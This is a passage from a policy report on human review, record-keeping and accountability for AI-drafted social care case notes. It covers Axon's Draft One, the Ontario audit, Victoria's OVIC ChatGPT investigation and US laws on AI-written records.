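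Some fields should stay empty until the worker completes them. According to Axon, Draft One's model has instructions to leave a marked gap wherever a report needs a detail the model doesn't have, such as a suspect's height. In a demonstration covered by Westword, a Denver newspaper, an officer took a report of a stolen vehicle. Each paragraph of the draft ended with a bracketed instruction, such as one to insert observations of the parking lot. The officer said he could not copy the text out until he removed the brackets.

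As EFF points out, however, the officer could delete the placeholders instead of filling them in. The method also depends on the model detecting which details are missing. If it invents the suspect's height, there is no placeholder to fill in.

A council can avoid the second problem by setting in the template which fields always start blank. In a home-visit note, these could be consent, what the worker saw, and whether she spoke to the person alone, whatever the model produced. The list of blank fields should be short, or tired staff will fill them with stock answers.

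### Attestation and the Ontario audit

An attestation is a worker's recorded statement that she has reviewed the draft and accepts it as accurate. The Auditor General of Ontario found that doctors had official guidance to review the notes from their AI scribes but did not have to confirm in the software that they had done so. After describing the errors in the procurement tests, the auditor recommended that Supply Ontario make suppliers build in a control that enforces an attestation. The C.D. Howe Institute summarises this as requiring clinicians to confirm their review before a note becomes final in the patient's record.

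Supply Ontario agreed, but promised less than the auditor had asked for. It will work with suppliers to find out whether mandatory confirmation is feasible in future purchases, which leaves out the 20 products it has already approved. It fully accepted every recommendation except the one on how to score bids. The auditor follows up on recommendations after two and five years, so it should first check Supply Ontario's progress in 2028.

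Staff may come to sign even an enforced attestation without doing the review. Draft One prompts officers to sign a statement that they have reviewed the report and made the necessary edits, but EFF found no way to tell whether they had. A more specific statement is harder to sign without thinking. Mr Ellis's social worker might write: "I checked the entries on medication, safeguarding and consent against the transcript on 15 May. I did not replay the recording." If the software logs when she opens the transcript, a manager can at least check whether she opened it.

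The software should not pre-fill the worker's attestation, since that would itself be default-filled content. She could choose from a few options each time, including "I have not checked this against the source". A note with that answer would stay a draft, or go into the record with a warning if the case is urgent. Without that option, a worker who has run out of time has to either lie or leave the file empty.

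### Marking AI-drafted text

With a visible mark, later readers can see that software wrote the first version, and the notes are easy to find. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida requires a disclosure at the bottom of each AI-drafted report, and a keyword search found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months. The police department in Lafayette, Indiana, which had no such requirement, told EFF that it could not produce a list of AI-drafted reports.

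A council needs such a list when a supplier discovers a fault. If an update in March caused the tool to mix up speakers, the council needs to know which notes the tool drafted that month. The mark should therefore include the product, the version and the date. It should appear in a separate field of the record as well as in the text, because a line of text is easy to lose when somebody copies part of a note into another document.

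Marks become less useful as more notes carry them. If nine notes in ten have the same mark, a judge learns little from it. The attestation is more informative because it shows what the worker checked. A mark could also lead a reader to distrust an accurate note, but that risk is worth taking because the alternative is to hide how the note was made.

### Keeping drafts, edits and recordings

Draft One doesn't save its first draft or any later version. An Axon product manager said the company didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers. The logs record that an officer requested a draft, signed the acknowledgement or changed a setting, but not what the officer changed in the text. If the final report contains a false sentence, the system has no record of whether the officer or the model wrote it.

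An organisation has to keep both the first draft and the signed note to answer that question. It also needs the recording to find out whether anyone said the sentence.

The recording is also the most private of the three. Mr Ellis's would include his voice, his daughter's remarks and whatever they said about the neighbours. Each recording an organisation keeps adds to what a breach could expose. The Ontario audit describes a 2024 breach in which an unapproved transcription tool recorded patients' details at a hospital meeting, then automatically sent its notes to current and former staff.

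Dumfries and Galloway has its supplier delete material after 90 days, and staff can ask for earlier deletion. That is long enough to check a sample of notes, but much too short for a court case that begins the following year or for an adult who asks to see a childhood file. Keeping every recording for decades, however, would expose thousands of people in order to settle a few disputes.

A reasonable compromise is to delete recordings after a short fixed period unless someone places a hold on them. A complaint, a safeguarding enquiry or a likely court case should trigger a hold automatically. The worker should tell the person when the recording will be deleted, so that he can read the note and object before then. She should not be able to delete the recording early on her own, because it is also the evidence for checking her work.

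First drafts are less intrusive than recordings, but they may contain false statements that the worker later removed. If a deleted claim about suicidal thoughts stays in the case file as "version 1", the next worker may read it and believe it. Drafts should therefore be stored separately, where only auditors and complaint investigators can open them.

### Second reviews and random samples

For a high-risk document, a manager can check the draft after the worker has. If the worker misses half the errors and the manager misses half of what remains, a quarter of the errors would survive. But if the worker relies on the manager and starts missing 80%, 40% would survive. A second review can lose much of its value this way, and the manager may likewise assume that the worker was careful.

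It helps to give the worker and the manager different review tasks. The worker can check every statement, while the manager asks to see the source for the five or ten that the recommendation depends on.

Each month, someone other than the author compares a random sample of signed notes with their recordings, before the recordings are due for deletion, to measure what the first review missed. The sample has to be large enough to be likely to include a note with a serious error if such errors are common. If one signed note in ten contains a serious error, a sample of 20 will include no such note about 12% of the time, and a sample of five will include none 59% of the time, so a manager who finds no errors in five notes has learned very little.

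By the same arithmetic, two or three notes are too few to judge an individual worker fairly. Sampling is better for assessing the tool and the team, and for comparing groups of clients. Reviewers may want to sample extra notes from visits with an interpreter or with people who have speech difficulties, because errors may cluster there.

### Planted errors

Draft One has a setting that adds silly sentences to drafts at random, such as one about a flying squirrel entering the scene. If an officer leaves such a sentence in, it is easy to tell that they didn't read the draft. Stanley quotes Axon's chief executive as conceding that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use" the setting.

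A planted sentence about a squirrel tests only whether somebody read the text. A social worker could delete it and still accept a false statement that Mr Ellis has fallen twice, because that statement sounds normal. Planting a false statement about a fall would be a better test, but it could do real harm if it reached his record. The software would have to track every planted sentence and block the filing of any note that still contained one, and the block could fail.

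Planting realistic errors in fictional cases during training, as Raka and colleagues propose for medical trainees, is safer because it puts nobody's file at risk. People are probably more careful when they know they are in training, so they may catch more errors than they would in real work. The exercise would still show staff which kinds of error they tend to miss.

### Why a low edit rate is ambiguous

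An organisation that keeps both the first draft and the signed note can use software to calculate how much each worker changes. But a low figure is hard to interpret, as it was with the GPs who corrected very few documents, because the tool may be excellent or the worker may not be reading the drafts.

The edit rate can also fall over time even if the tool invents just as many facts. Morgan said that Magic Notes adapts to staff's style if they rewrite notes inside it. They would then have fewer phrases to correct. They would also make fewer edits if they grew tired of checking.

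A high edit rate is also hard to interpret, because a worker can rewrite every sentence for tone and leave a false statement in. Edit rates are most useful for choosing which notes to sample. If a team changes 2% of the words and a sample of its notes, checked against the recordings, has almost no errors, the tool is probably working well. If the sample has many errors, the team is skimming. A manager should not set a minimum edit rate, since staff could meet it with trivial edits.

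### Dumfries and Galloway's rules

Dumfries and Galloway combines several of these controls. Training is compulsory, staff must edit every note and take ownership of it, and first-line managers carry out extra checks. Using the tool is voluntary, and Morgan said he wanted people to gain confidence by watching their colleagues use it.

Voluntary use has a safety benefit, since a worker who doesn't trust the tool can write her own note. But it also makes the tool harder to evaluate, because the 300 or so regular users chose it and may be more comfortable with technology, or have more paperwork, than the other 800 people the council trained.

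To prevent poor drafts, the council also gave the supplier 10 to 20 anonymised examples of good case notes to build its template from. The choice of template matters, since Morgan finds that the one for general meetings includes talk about the weather and the football, while the one for formal supervision leaves it out.

When someone asked whether staff would become complacent as the tools improved, Morgan said quality assurance had to be good enough to prevent it, which rightly puts the duty on the organisation. But he gave no count of errors before or after the managers' checks, so we can't tell how well the rules work. The rule that staff must edit every note is the weakest, because staff can satisfy it by changing one word, and an accurate draft may need no changes.

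### A time budget

Review is worth the time it takes only up to a point, which a council can estimate for each type of document. A tool saves the time it takes to write the document by hand, minus the time it takes to run the tool and review the draft. Running the tool includes setting it up, copying the text across and writing the worker's short list of facts before she opens the draft. The table uses made-up numbers.

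| Minutes per document (illustrative) | Internal meeting note | Home-visit note | Court report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | 15 | 45 | 240 |
| Running the tool | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Saving before review | 12 | 35 | 230 |
| Review | 5 | 20 | 200 |
| Saving after review | 7 | 15 | 30 |

The third row shows the break-even point. If the worker spends more than 35 minutes reviewing a home-visit note, she would have been quicker writing it herself. Replaying a whole hour-long visit would put her 25 minutes behind.

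The court report has the smallest time saving for its size. The table assumes a reviewer checks 200 claims at a minute each. At the pace of the clinicians in the study by Chung and colleagues, the review would take about eight hours, twice as long as writing the report by hand. A worker who knows the case should be faster, but a council shouldn't assume that an AI-drafted court report saves time until it has measured how long the review takes.

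AI drafting may not save time. Stanley cites a randomised trial in one American police department in which officers who used AI wrote reports no faster than those who didn't. But this was one trial, it tested police reports rather than case records, and most social workers interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute said they saved time.

Suppose a social worker writes five home-visit notes and five meeting notes a week. By the table's figures, the tool saves her 235 minutes before review, and review takes 125 minutes, leaving a net saving of 110. In a survey of 350 social workers cited by the National Workload Action Group, respondents averaged 29 hours a week on a computer or doing paperwork, so the tool would save her about 6% of that time.

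### Reserving the saved time for review

Parker argues that councils should protect the time these tools save so that social workers can use it for review, rather than absorbing it as efficiency savings. This matters most when a council plans its caseloads, because counting all 235 minutes as free time would leave staff without the 125 they need for checking.

One more home visit a week would take two hours: one with the person, half an hour of travel and half an hour for the note. That is ten minutes more than the worker has left after review. If a manager doubled the worker's visits from one a day to two, the worker would need ten more hours a week. Even if she stopped reviewing, she would recover less than half of that time, and the rest would have to come from her other work or her evenings.

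Bruff described one council that adopted AI tools to clear a backlog. Its social workers got through many more cases, but they still worked very long hours and were disappointed with the quality of their time with people. Elsewhere, some junior managers had set a number of people for staff to see each week now that they had the tool. In a Canadian evaluation of AI medical scribes, about three quarters of clinicians reported saving time. Of those, about half used the time for other clinical or administrative tasks, and about a fifth saw or took on more patients.

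There is a serious argument for taking on more cases, since someone who has waited six months for an assessment gains nothing from a perfectly checked note about somebody else. A council may reasonably decide to spend the 110 minutes on its waiting list, but it should first measure how long review takes, put that time in workers' diaries, and count only the remainder as saved. Morgan said it was "okay" if a worker sometimes spent as long checking a record as she would have spent writing it.

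### A workflow for three documents

The workflow below applies stricter controls where the risk is higher. It assumes that the council allows AI drafting for all three documents, which some councils don't. Nobody has tested the controls together. Any legal duty to keep or delete records overrides the periods in the table.

| Control | Internal meeting note | Home-visit note | Court report |
|---|---|---|---|
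| Completed by hand | Decisions and who will act on them | Consent, what the worker saw, whether she spoke to the person alone | The worker's analysis and recommendation |
| Worker's review | Quick check of names, dates and decisions, the same day | Check of every statement somebody might act on, by the next working day | Audit of every claim, with its source noted beside it |
| Attestation | "I was there and have read this note" | States what she checked and against which source | States the same, and lists any claim she could not confirm |
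| Second check | Occasional sample | Monthly random sample against recordings | Manager checks the claims behind the recommendation before filing |
| Recording | Delete after sign-off, unless sampled | Delete after 90 days, unless there is a hold | Hold recordings of the visits it relies on until the case and any appeal end |
| First draft and edits | Keep for 90 days | Keep for a year in the separate store | Keep until the case and any appeal end |

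An internal meeting can still be high-risk. If colleagues meet to decide whether a child is safe at home, their note should get at least the same checks as a note of a home visit. The software can set the risk grade from the type of document and let staff raise it, but only a senior manager should be able to lower it. Axon's default settings for Draft One excluded incidents involving arrests or felonies, but by late 2024 its executives were saying that most departments already using it had it on for every incident.

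The hold on recordings should start as soon as anyone involved thinks the case may go to court. A social worker may write a court report months after the visits it describes, and by then the recordings that support her notes will have been deleted under a 90-day rule. While the recordings still exist, she should also go back to the existing visit notes and fully audit the passages she expects to rely on, since they didn't get a full audit the first time.

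## Who answers for a false entry

Suppose Mr Ellis's social worker signs his note without checking it, and a month later a housing officer rings him about his stairs. He asks how she got his details. According to his file, he consents to his information being shared with relevant agencies. In fact, he agreed only to let the social worker ask an occupational therapist about a stair rail.

The worker answers for signing that sentence, her employer for buying the tool and setting her caseload, the supplier for building the software, and regulators for deciding which rules apply to all of them.

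### The worker

The professional codes are older than AI drafting tools and contain no exception for text that software wrote. Social Work England's standards require social workers to keep clear, accurate and up-to-date records and to document how they reach decisions. The Scottish Social Services Council (SSSC), which registers social workers and many care staff in Scotland, also requires accurate records. Both regulators can restrict a worker's practice or remove her from the register, so signing an invented statement could in principle end her career.

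BASW and its American counterpart, the National Association of Social Workers (NASW), are membership bodies and can't take away a licence. Under BASW's code of ethics, social workers should record only relevant matters and specify where information came from. A worker who followed the code strictly would have to delete "no concerns" about alcohol, because that entry has no source. Under NASW's looser standard, social workers should take reasonable steps to make records accurate, which gives some protection to a worker who checked a draft carefully and still missed an error.

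Research commissioned by Social Work England found it was not always clear whether the social worker, her line manager or the software's maker was accountable for AI output. Many respondents thought social workers should be responsible for the accuracy of their own records. The regulator endorsed a recommendation to consider updating its standards, but did not commit to any particular change. In the same research, 86% of the social workers who had qualified in the previous five years said their training had not prepared them to use AI.

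The Ada Lovelace researchers warned that social workers could face professional or legal consequences for the tools' mistakes. According to Professional Social Work Magazine, they thought employers and policymakers were not fully mitigating the risks, which left frontline staff to manage them alone. No British regulator seems to have published a case of disciplining a social worker over an AI-drafted note, so it is unclear how much checking a disciplinary panel would expect.

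### The employer

Data protection law puts the main duty on the employer. In the UK, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the "controller", and for a case record that is normally the council or agency. It must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data and be able to show that it complies. A worker's signature is some evidence of this, but a council that has never checked a sample of its signed notes would have little other evidence.

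The Data Protection Act 2018 defines inaccurate data as data that is incorrect or misleading on a matter of fact. "Misleading" could cover much default-filled content, such as "no safeguarding concerns identified" after a visit where nobody considered abuse.

Mr Ellis can ask the council to correct the consent entry. It normally has a month to respond, or up to three for a complex request. He can also ask it to restrict its use of the entry while it checks. If it corrects the entry, it must tell everyone who received the old version, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Once the council has deleted the recording, though, he may find it hard to prove that the entry is wrong, because he will have only his own account to set against a signed note.

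The right is weaker for opinions. If the worker wrote that Mr Ellis's memory seemed to be failing, the council could keep her view on file as long as the record clearly presented it as hers. The draft's "Mr Ellis is forgetful" would not meet that condition, because it states his daughter's opinion as fact.

American rules are patchier. Patients can ask a provider to amend their records under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, and a provider that refuses must let them add a statement of disagreement. But HIPAA covers health providers and insurers, and many social services agencies fall outside it.

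### The Victorian child protection case

The fullest official account of an employer answering for AI-written text comes from Australia. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC) regulates privacy in Victoria's public sector. Its *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) concerns a report to the Children's Court. The court was deciding how to protect a young child whose parents had been charged with sexual offences against someone else. It had already removed the child from the parents' care under interim orders.

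Around September 2023, a child protection worker used ChatGPT to help write a report. One passage described how the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. A later passage, written by ChatGPT, counted the same doll among the parents' strengths, as one of the "age-appropriate toys" they had provided.

The worker's team manager reviewed the report and signed it off, and the department filed it. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a departmental lawyer read it and noticed the odd language and the weak risk assessment. The department withdrew the report, filed a replacement and told the people affected. The error did not change any decision about the child.

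Anyone who compared the two passages could have seen the contradiction, even without the case file, but both the worker and the manager missed it. The worker claimed to have checked and edited ChatGPT's output.

The worker also denied entering personal information. Neither the department nor OVIC could see what staff typed into ChatGPT, but OVIC concluded that the worker had probably entered names. Names appeared throughout the passages that read like ChatGPT's work, and colleagues described a demonstration in which the worker typed in clients' names. OVIC also doubted that somebody trying to save time would take every name out and then put them all back.

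#### What the department breached

OVIC found that the department had contravened two of Victoria's Information Privacy Principles. Principle 3.1 requires reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate, complete and up to date, and principle 4.1 requires reasonable steps to protect it from misuse and unauthorised disclosure.

The department argued that it already had controls, including a technology policy, online privacy training, a code of conduct and three briefings for managers that mentioned AI. It pointed out that the worker had broken several provisions of the policy. OVIC replied that staff could not be expected to learn how to use a new kind of tool from general rules. The department had not trained ordinary staff on generative AI, given them specific rules about it, or restricted their access to it. The department was therefore in breach even though the worker had broken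 its policy.

OVIC also treats text that an AI tool generates about a person as a new collection of personal information. The department was therefore responsible for the false description of the doll from the moment ChatGPT produced it, regardless of what the worker had typed in.

#### How far the practice had spread

The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year, and found 100 with signs that somebody might have used ChatGPT. The reviewers often could not tell whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from poor practice in the unit, and sometimes disagreed. One suspect passage described a family home in the style of a novel, with empty pizza boxes, a maze of toys and mildew "creeping up the walls". A worker may have observed these details or they may have been invented, and it is hard to tell which without the prompts.

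Nearly 900 staff, almost 13% of the department, opened the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. The chief information officer emailed them to ask what they used it for, and ten replied.

New Zealand's Department of Corrections had more evidence to examine when it found probation staff using AI for formal reports. Otago Daily Times' *Corrections labels staff's AI use as 'unacceptable'* reports that the department blocks public chatbots and allows only Microsoft's Copilot Chat, whose prompts it can search and export. RNZ, the public broadcaster, understood that the reports included some about extended supervision orders, which keep certain offenders under supervision after their sentences end. Corrections already banned the use of Copilot for any report containing personal information, so its rules were clearer than Victoria's had been, but some staff still broke them.

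#### The order and its end date

In September 2024, OVIC ordered the Victorian department to tell child protection staff not to use web-based generative AI text tools for work. The department also had to block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, regularly check for new ones to block, and stop staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot. Failing to comply is a criminal offence, and a body corporate can be fined up to 3,000 penalty units, or about A$590,000 at the 2024 rate.

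The department accepted both breaches but called the case isolated. It also claimed that OVIC had not found any staff using generative AI for sensitive work, but OVIC pointed out that it had. In the same letter, the department's secretary agreed that poorly checked output from "secure and sanctioned" tools could also make records inaccurate.

The blocking duties run until 5 November 2026, so they were still in force in early October. The department's last progress report was due on 3 September. OVIC has announced no extension or change on its page about the case, but it last updated that page in September 2024, so there could have been one since.

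The instruction to staff and the privacy principles will still apply after the blocking duties lapse, because the order gives no end date for the instruction and the principles don't depend on the order. OVIC had already judged that the AI guidance the department issued after the incident was not enough for child protection. If the department lifts the block and relies on that guidance alone, it will probably breach the same principles again. It could instead bring in an approved tool with stronger controls. OVIC accepted in 2024 that the technology might improve, but wanted the "highest standards of verifiable evidence" before it would relax the order.

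#### A signature does not protect the employer

OVIC's *Use of enterprise Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) later extended the lesson to licensed tools. Under the guidance, public bodies are responsible for everything their AI tools generate and cannot excuse a breach by blaming AI.

In one of OVIC's fictional examples, an officer asks a tool to draft a letter rejecting Person A's application, based on an earlier letter to Person B. The six-page draft contains Person B's details, but the officer only skims it before signing and sending it. OVIC would treat this as a breach by the organisation, and adds that Person A has reason to doubt whether the decision rested on the right facts.

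In another example, a regulator's officer has a 20-page complaint cut down to two pages and sends the summary to the department complained about. The summary leaves out key allegations and plays down the harm, and the department offers the woman who complained $1,000 when she had asked for $20,000. OVIC thinks this would probably breach the accuracy principle, which also requires information to be complete. An employer therefore needs to check drafts for omissions as well as invented statements.

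### The supplier

A supplier's duties come mostly from its contract. When a supplier handles recordings only on a council's instructions, UK law treats it as a "processor", which must keep the data secure and follow those instructions. The duty to keep records accurate stays with the council. If the software records a fall that never happened while working as the contract describes, the supplier may have broken no data protection rule.

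A council can fill much of this gap when it buys the tool. Useful terms would require the supplier to:

- disclose measured error rates for each type of document, and how it measured them
- give notice before changing the model or the template
- tell customers promptly about any fault that put false statements into notes, and help them find the affected records
- keep first drafts and logs for as long as the council needs them
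- pay the cost of correcting records when the fault was in the software

The last term is likely to be the hardest to get. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability, and a supplier can fairly object that it cannot control whether staff read the drafts. In response, a council could accept the cost of errors that a normal review would catch and ask the supplier to cover faults that affect many notes at once.

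Medical device law can give makers duties that customers don't have to negotiate. In the UK, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. NHS England's 2025 guidance on scribes says that products which use generative AI to summarise are likely to qualify. Makers of medical devices have to register them, keep evidence of safety and report serious incidents. A tool intended for social care assessments has no medical purpose, so its maker has none of these duties, even if the tool uses the same model to write the same kind of summary.

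The difference in protection is smaller than it sounds. Makers of the lowest-risk class of device generally declare their own compliance with the rules, and no independent body tests the product. American law excludes much administrative and record-keeping software from the device rules. In December 2025 the US health department proposed dropping a rule that makes suppliers of certified health-record software explain how certain AI tools were developed and tested. The rule was written for tools that support clinical decisions and may not cover a scribe that only drafts notes, but dropping it would still leave clinics with less information about the AI in their systems.

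### False bills

In the United States, a false entry can also lead to a false bill. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for many counselling and disability services, and the case note is the evidence that the service took place. If a draft includes "coping strategies reviewed" and nobody reviewed any, the agency may be claiming for work it did not do.

The federal False Claims Act applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim to the government or causes someone else to submit one. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so the government doesn't have to prove an intention to cheat. An honest mistake is not enough, but an agency that knew its tool filled empty fields with stock answers, and kept billing from unread notes, would find it hard to claim it had made one. The false statement must also matter to the payment, so an invented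 treatment might count but an invented remark about the weather would not.

Liability under the Act is three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim, at least $14,000 in 2025. For 200 false claims of $100 each, tripling the loss gives $60,000, but the penalties would come to at least $2.8 million. Because the Act covers people who cause a false claim, a prosecutor might also pursue a supplier whose template inserted services nobody provided. No court seems to have decided such a case about an AI scribe.

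NASW's code separately requires social workers to bill accurately for the services they provided. A worker whose employer pushes her to sign unread notes so it can bill for them therefore risks breaking two rules.

### Laws that require review or a signature

Professional regulators supervise people, and privacy regulators supervise what organisations do with data. Before councils buy a tool for social care, neither kind of regulator normally tests whether it writes accurate notes. Some American states have begun to legislate, though they regulate the person using the tool more than the tool itself.

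The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* is the law closest to human services. It took effect on 1 August 2025 and covers licensed social workers, counsellors and psychologists who provide therapy, but not physicians. By December 2025 the legislature had added it to the state's permanent code.

The Act allows professionals to use AI to prepare therapy notes if they keep "full responsibility" for the output. If a session is recorded or transcribed, the client must first be told in writing that the therapist will use AI and why, and must consent in writing. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent, and neither would a sentence in the draft saying that the client consented. Each violation can cost up to $10,000.

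The Act expressly requires a professional to review and approve AI-written treatment plans and recommendations. It has no such rule for ordinary notes. A therapist who signs a note without reading it is responsible for what it contains, but she has not broken a specific duty to read it. This distinction seems strange, because the next treatment plan may be based on the note.

The Act also forbids professionals from letting AI detect emotions or mental states. If an AI scribe analyses a client's voice and writes "appeared anxious", the therapist may be breaking the law even if the client was anxious. She can still add her own observation that the client's hands were shaking.

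Utah and California passed laws on AI-drafted police reports in the same year. Utah's took effect in May 2025 and California's in January 2026. Neither law covers human services, but both go further on signatures than Illinois does.

| Law | What the author must do | What people are told | First draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois (therapy) | Take full responsibility; review and approve treatment plans and recommendations | The client is told in writing, and must consent, if the session is recorded or transcribed | No rule |
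| Utah (police) | Certify that they reviewed the report for accuracy | The report has a notice that it contains AI-generated content | No rule |
| California (police) | Sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true | The report names the AI program used | Kept for as long as the final report |

California's rule that first drafts must be kept is the most useful one for social care to copy, because Draft One did not save them. The law also requires a record of who used the AI and which footage it worked from. Without these records, a signature shows who to blame for a false entry but not how it got into the report.

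Mondaq's *Fair Work Commission's New Powers To Handle AI-generated Claims* describes even stricter rules, which will apply to employment disputes at the Australian tribunal from 20 October 2026. Anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document must disclose it, check every detail and include a statement that they have done so. They can't rely only on another AI tool for the check. AI may help to edit a witness statement but must not supply its facts, which have to come from the witness's own knowledge. If someone hides their use of AI, the commission can give the document less weight, ignore it, order costs or dismiss the case.

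The rule on witness statements would suit social work court reports, since the worker is in effect a witness to what she saw and heard. The penalty is also appropriate, because a council that knew a family court might disregard an unverified report would have a strong reason to give its staff time to verify it.

### Can the worker answer for all of it?

Most of these rules still end with one person's signature. An obvious objection is that the signer is the person least able to test the tool. She can't see its error rates, and nobody may tell her when the supplier changes the model. She signs perhaps ten notes a week, so a fault that affects one note in 50 might reach her once in five weeks. The supplier can look for the same fault in thousands of notes. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system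 fails, despite having had little control over it. The term fits a social worker who still has four drafts to read at six in the evening.

The reply is that professional judgement can't be delegated. The worker met Mr Ellis, and other people will act on the note because she vouches for it. If she could disown a false sentence by blaming the software, they would have very little reason to trust her signature or the record. The Victorian department's own AI guidance likewise required staff to be able to explain, justify and take ownership of their advice and decisions.

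The reply is right about the worker's duty, but that duty doesn't rule out duties for others. She can answer for whether "denied suicidal thoughts" matches what her client said, but not for how often the tool writes that phrase when nobody has asked about suicide. OVIC treated these responsibilities as separate when it held the department in breach over a report that a worker had written in violation of department policy.

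One way to assign responsibility is to ask who could have prevented the error. If a worker had the transcript and an hour to check it, but signed off a false entry that a client had denied suicidal thoughts without looking, she should answer for it. If her manager had booked her so many visits that she had no time to check, most of the blame belongs with the employer. If the supplier released a faulty update and told nobody, the supplier should answer for the error, along with any council that kept using the tool for months without sampling any notes.

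### A shared-duty model

Other bodies have also proposed parts of Digital Rights Watch's model for dividing responsibility. Social Work England's research summary gives employers the job of buying tools responsibly, preparing staff and checking the quality of AI output. The Ada Lovelace Institute has called for guidance with clear lines of accountability. The principle is not new to social care, since the SSSC already publishes a code for employers alongside its code for workers.

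Nobody seems to have combined these proposals into one scheme for AI-drafted case records. A workable scheme would give each party duties that only it can carry out, and require it to keep proof that it has done so.

| Party | Answers for | Proof it should be able to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | What she signs, and admitting what she could not check | A note of what she checked and against which source |
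| Employer | Choice of tool, training, time for review, sampling and correction | Sample results, caseload figures and a log of corrections |
| Supplier | Known error rates, notice of changes and faults in the software | Test results for the current version and dated fault notices |
| Regulator | Clear standards, and minimum tests before councils buy a tool | Published rules and the results of its inspections |

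The regulator's row is furthest from current practice. Parker warns that without proper regulation, testing and guidance, one widely reported error could make the whole sector abandon the technology. That would be a poor outcome if, as she thinks possible, the tools can write notes as good as an overstretched social worker's.

When responsibility is shared, each party can blame the others. Mr Ellis could complain to the worker, who blames the tool, and then to the supplier, who says the worker should have read the draft. He should not have to work out which of them is right. The council should first answer to him, correct the record and tell everyone who received it. It can then find out what went wrong and recover the cost from the supplier if the software was at fault.
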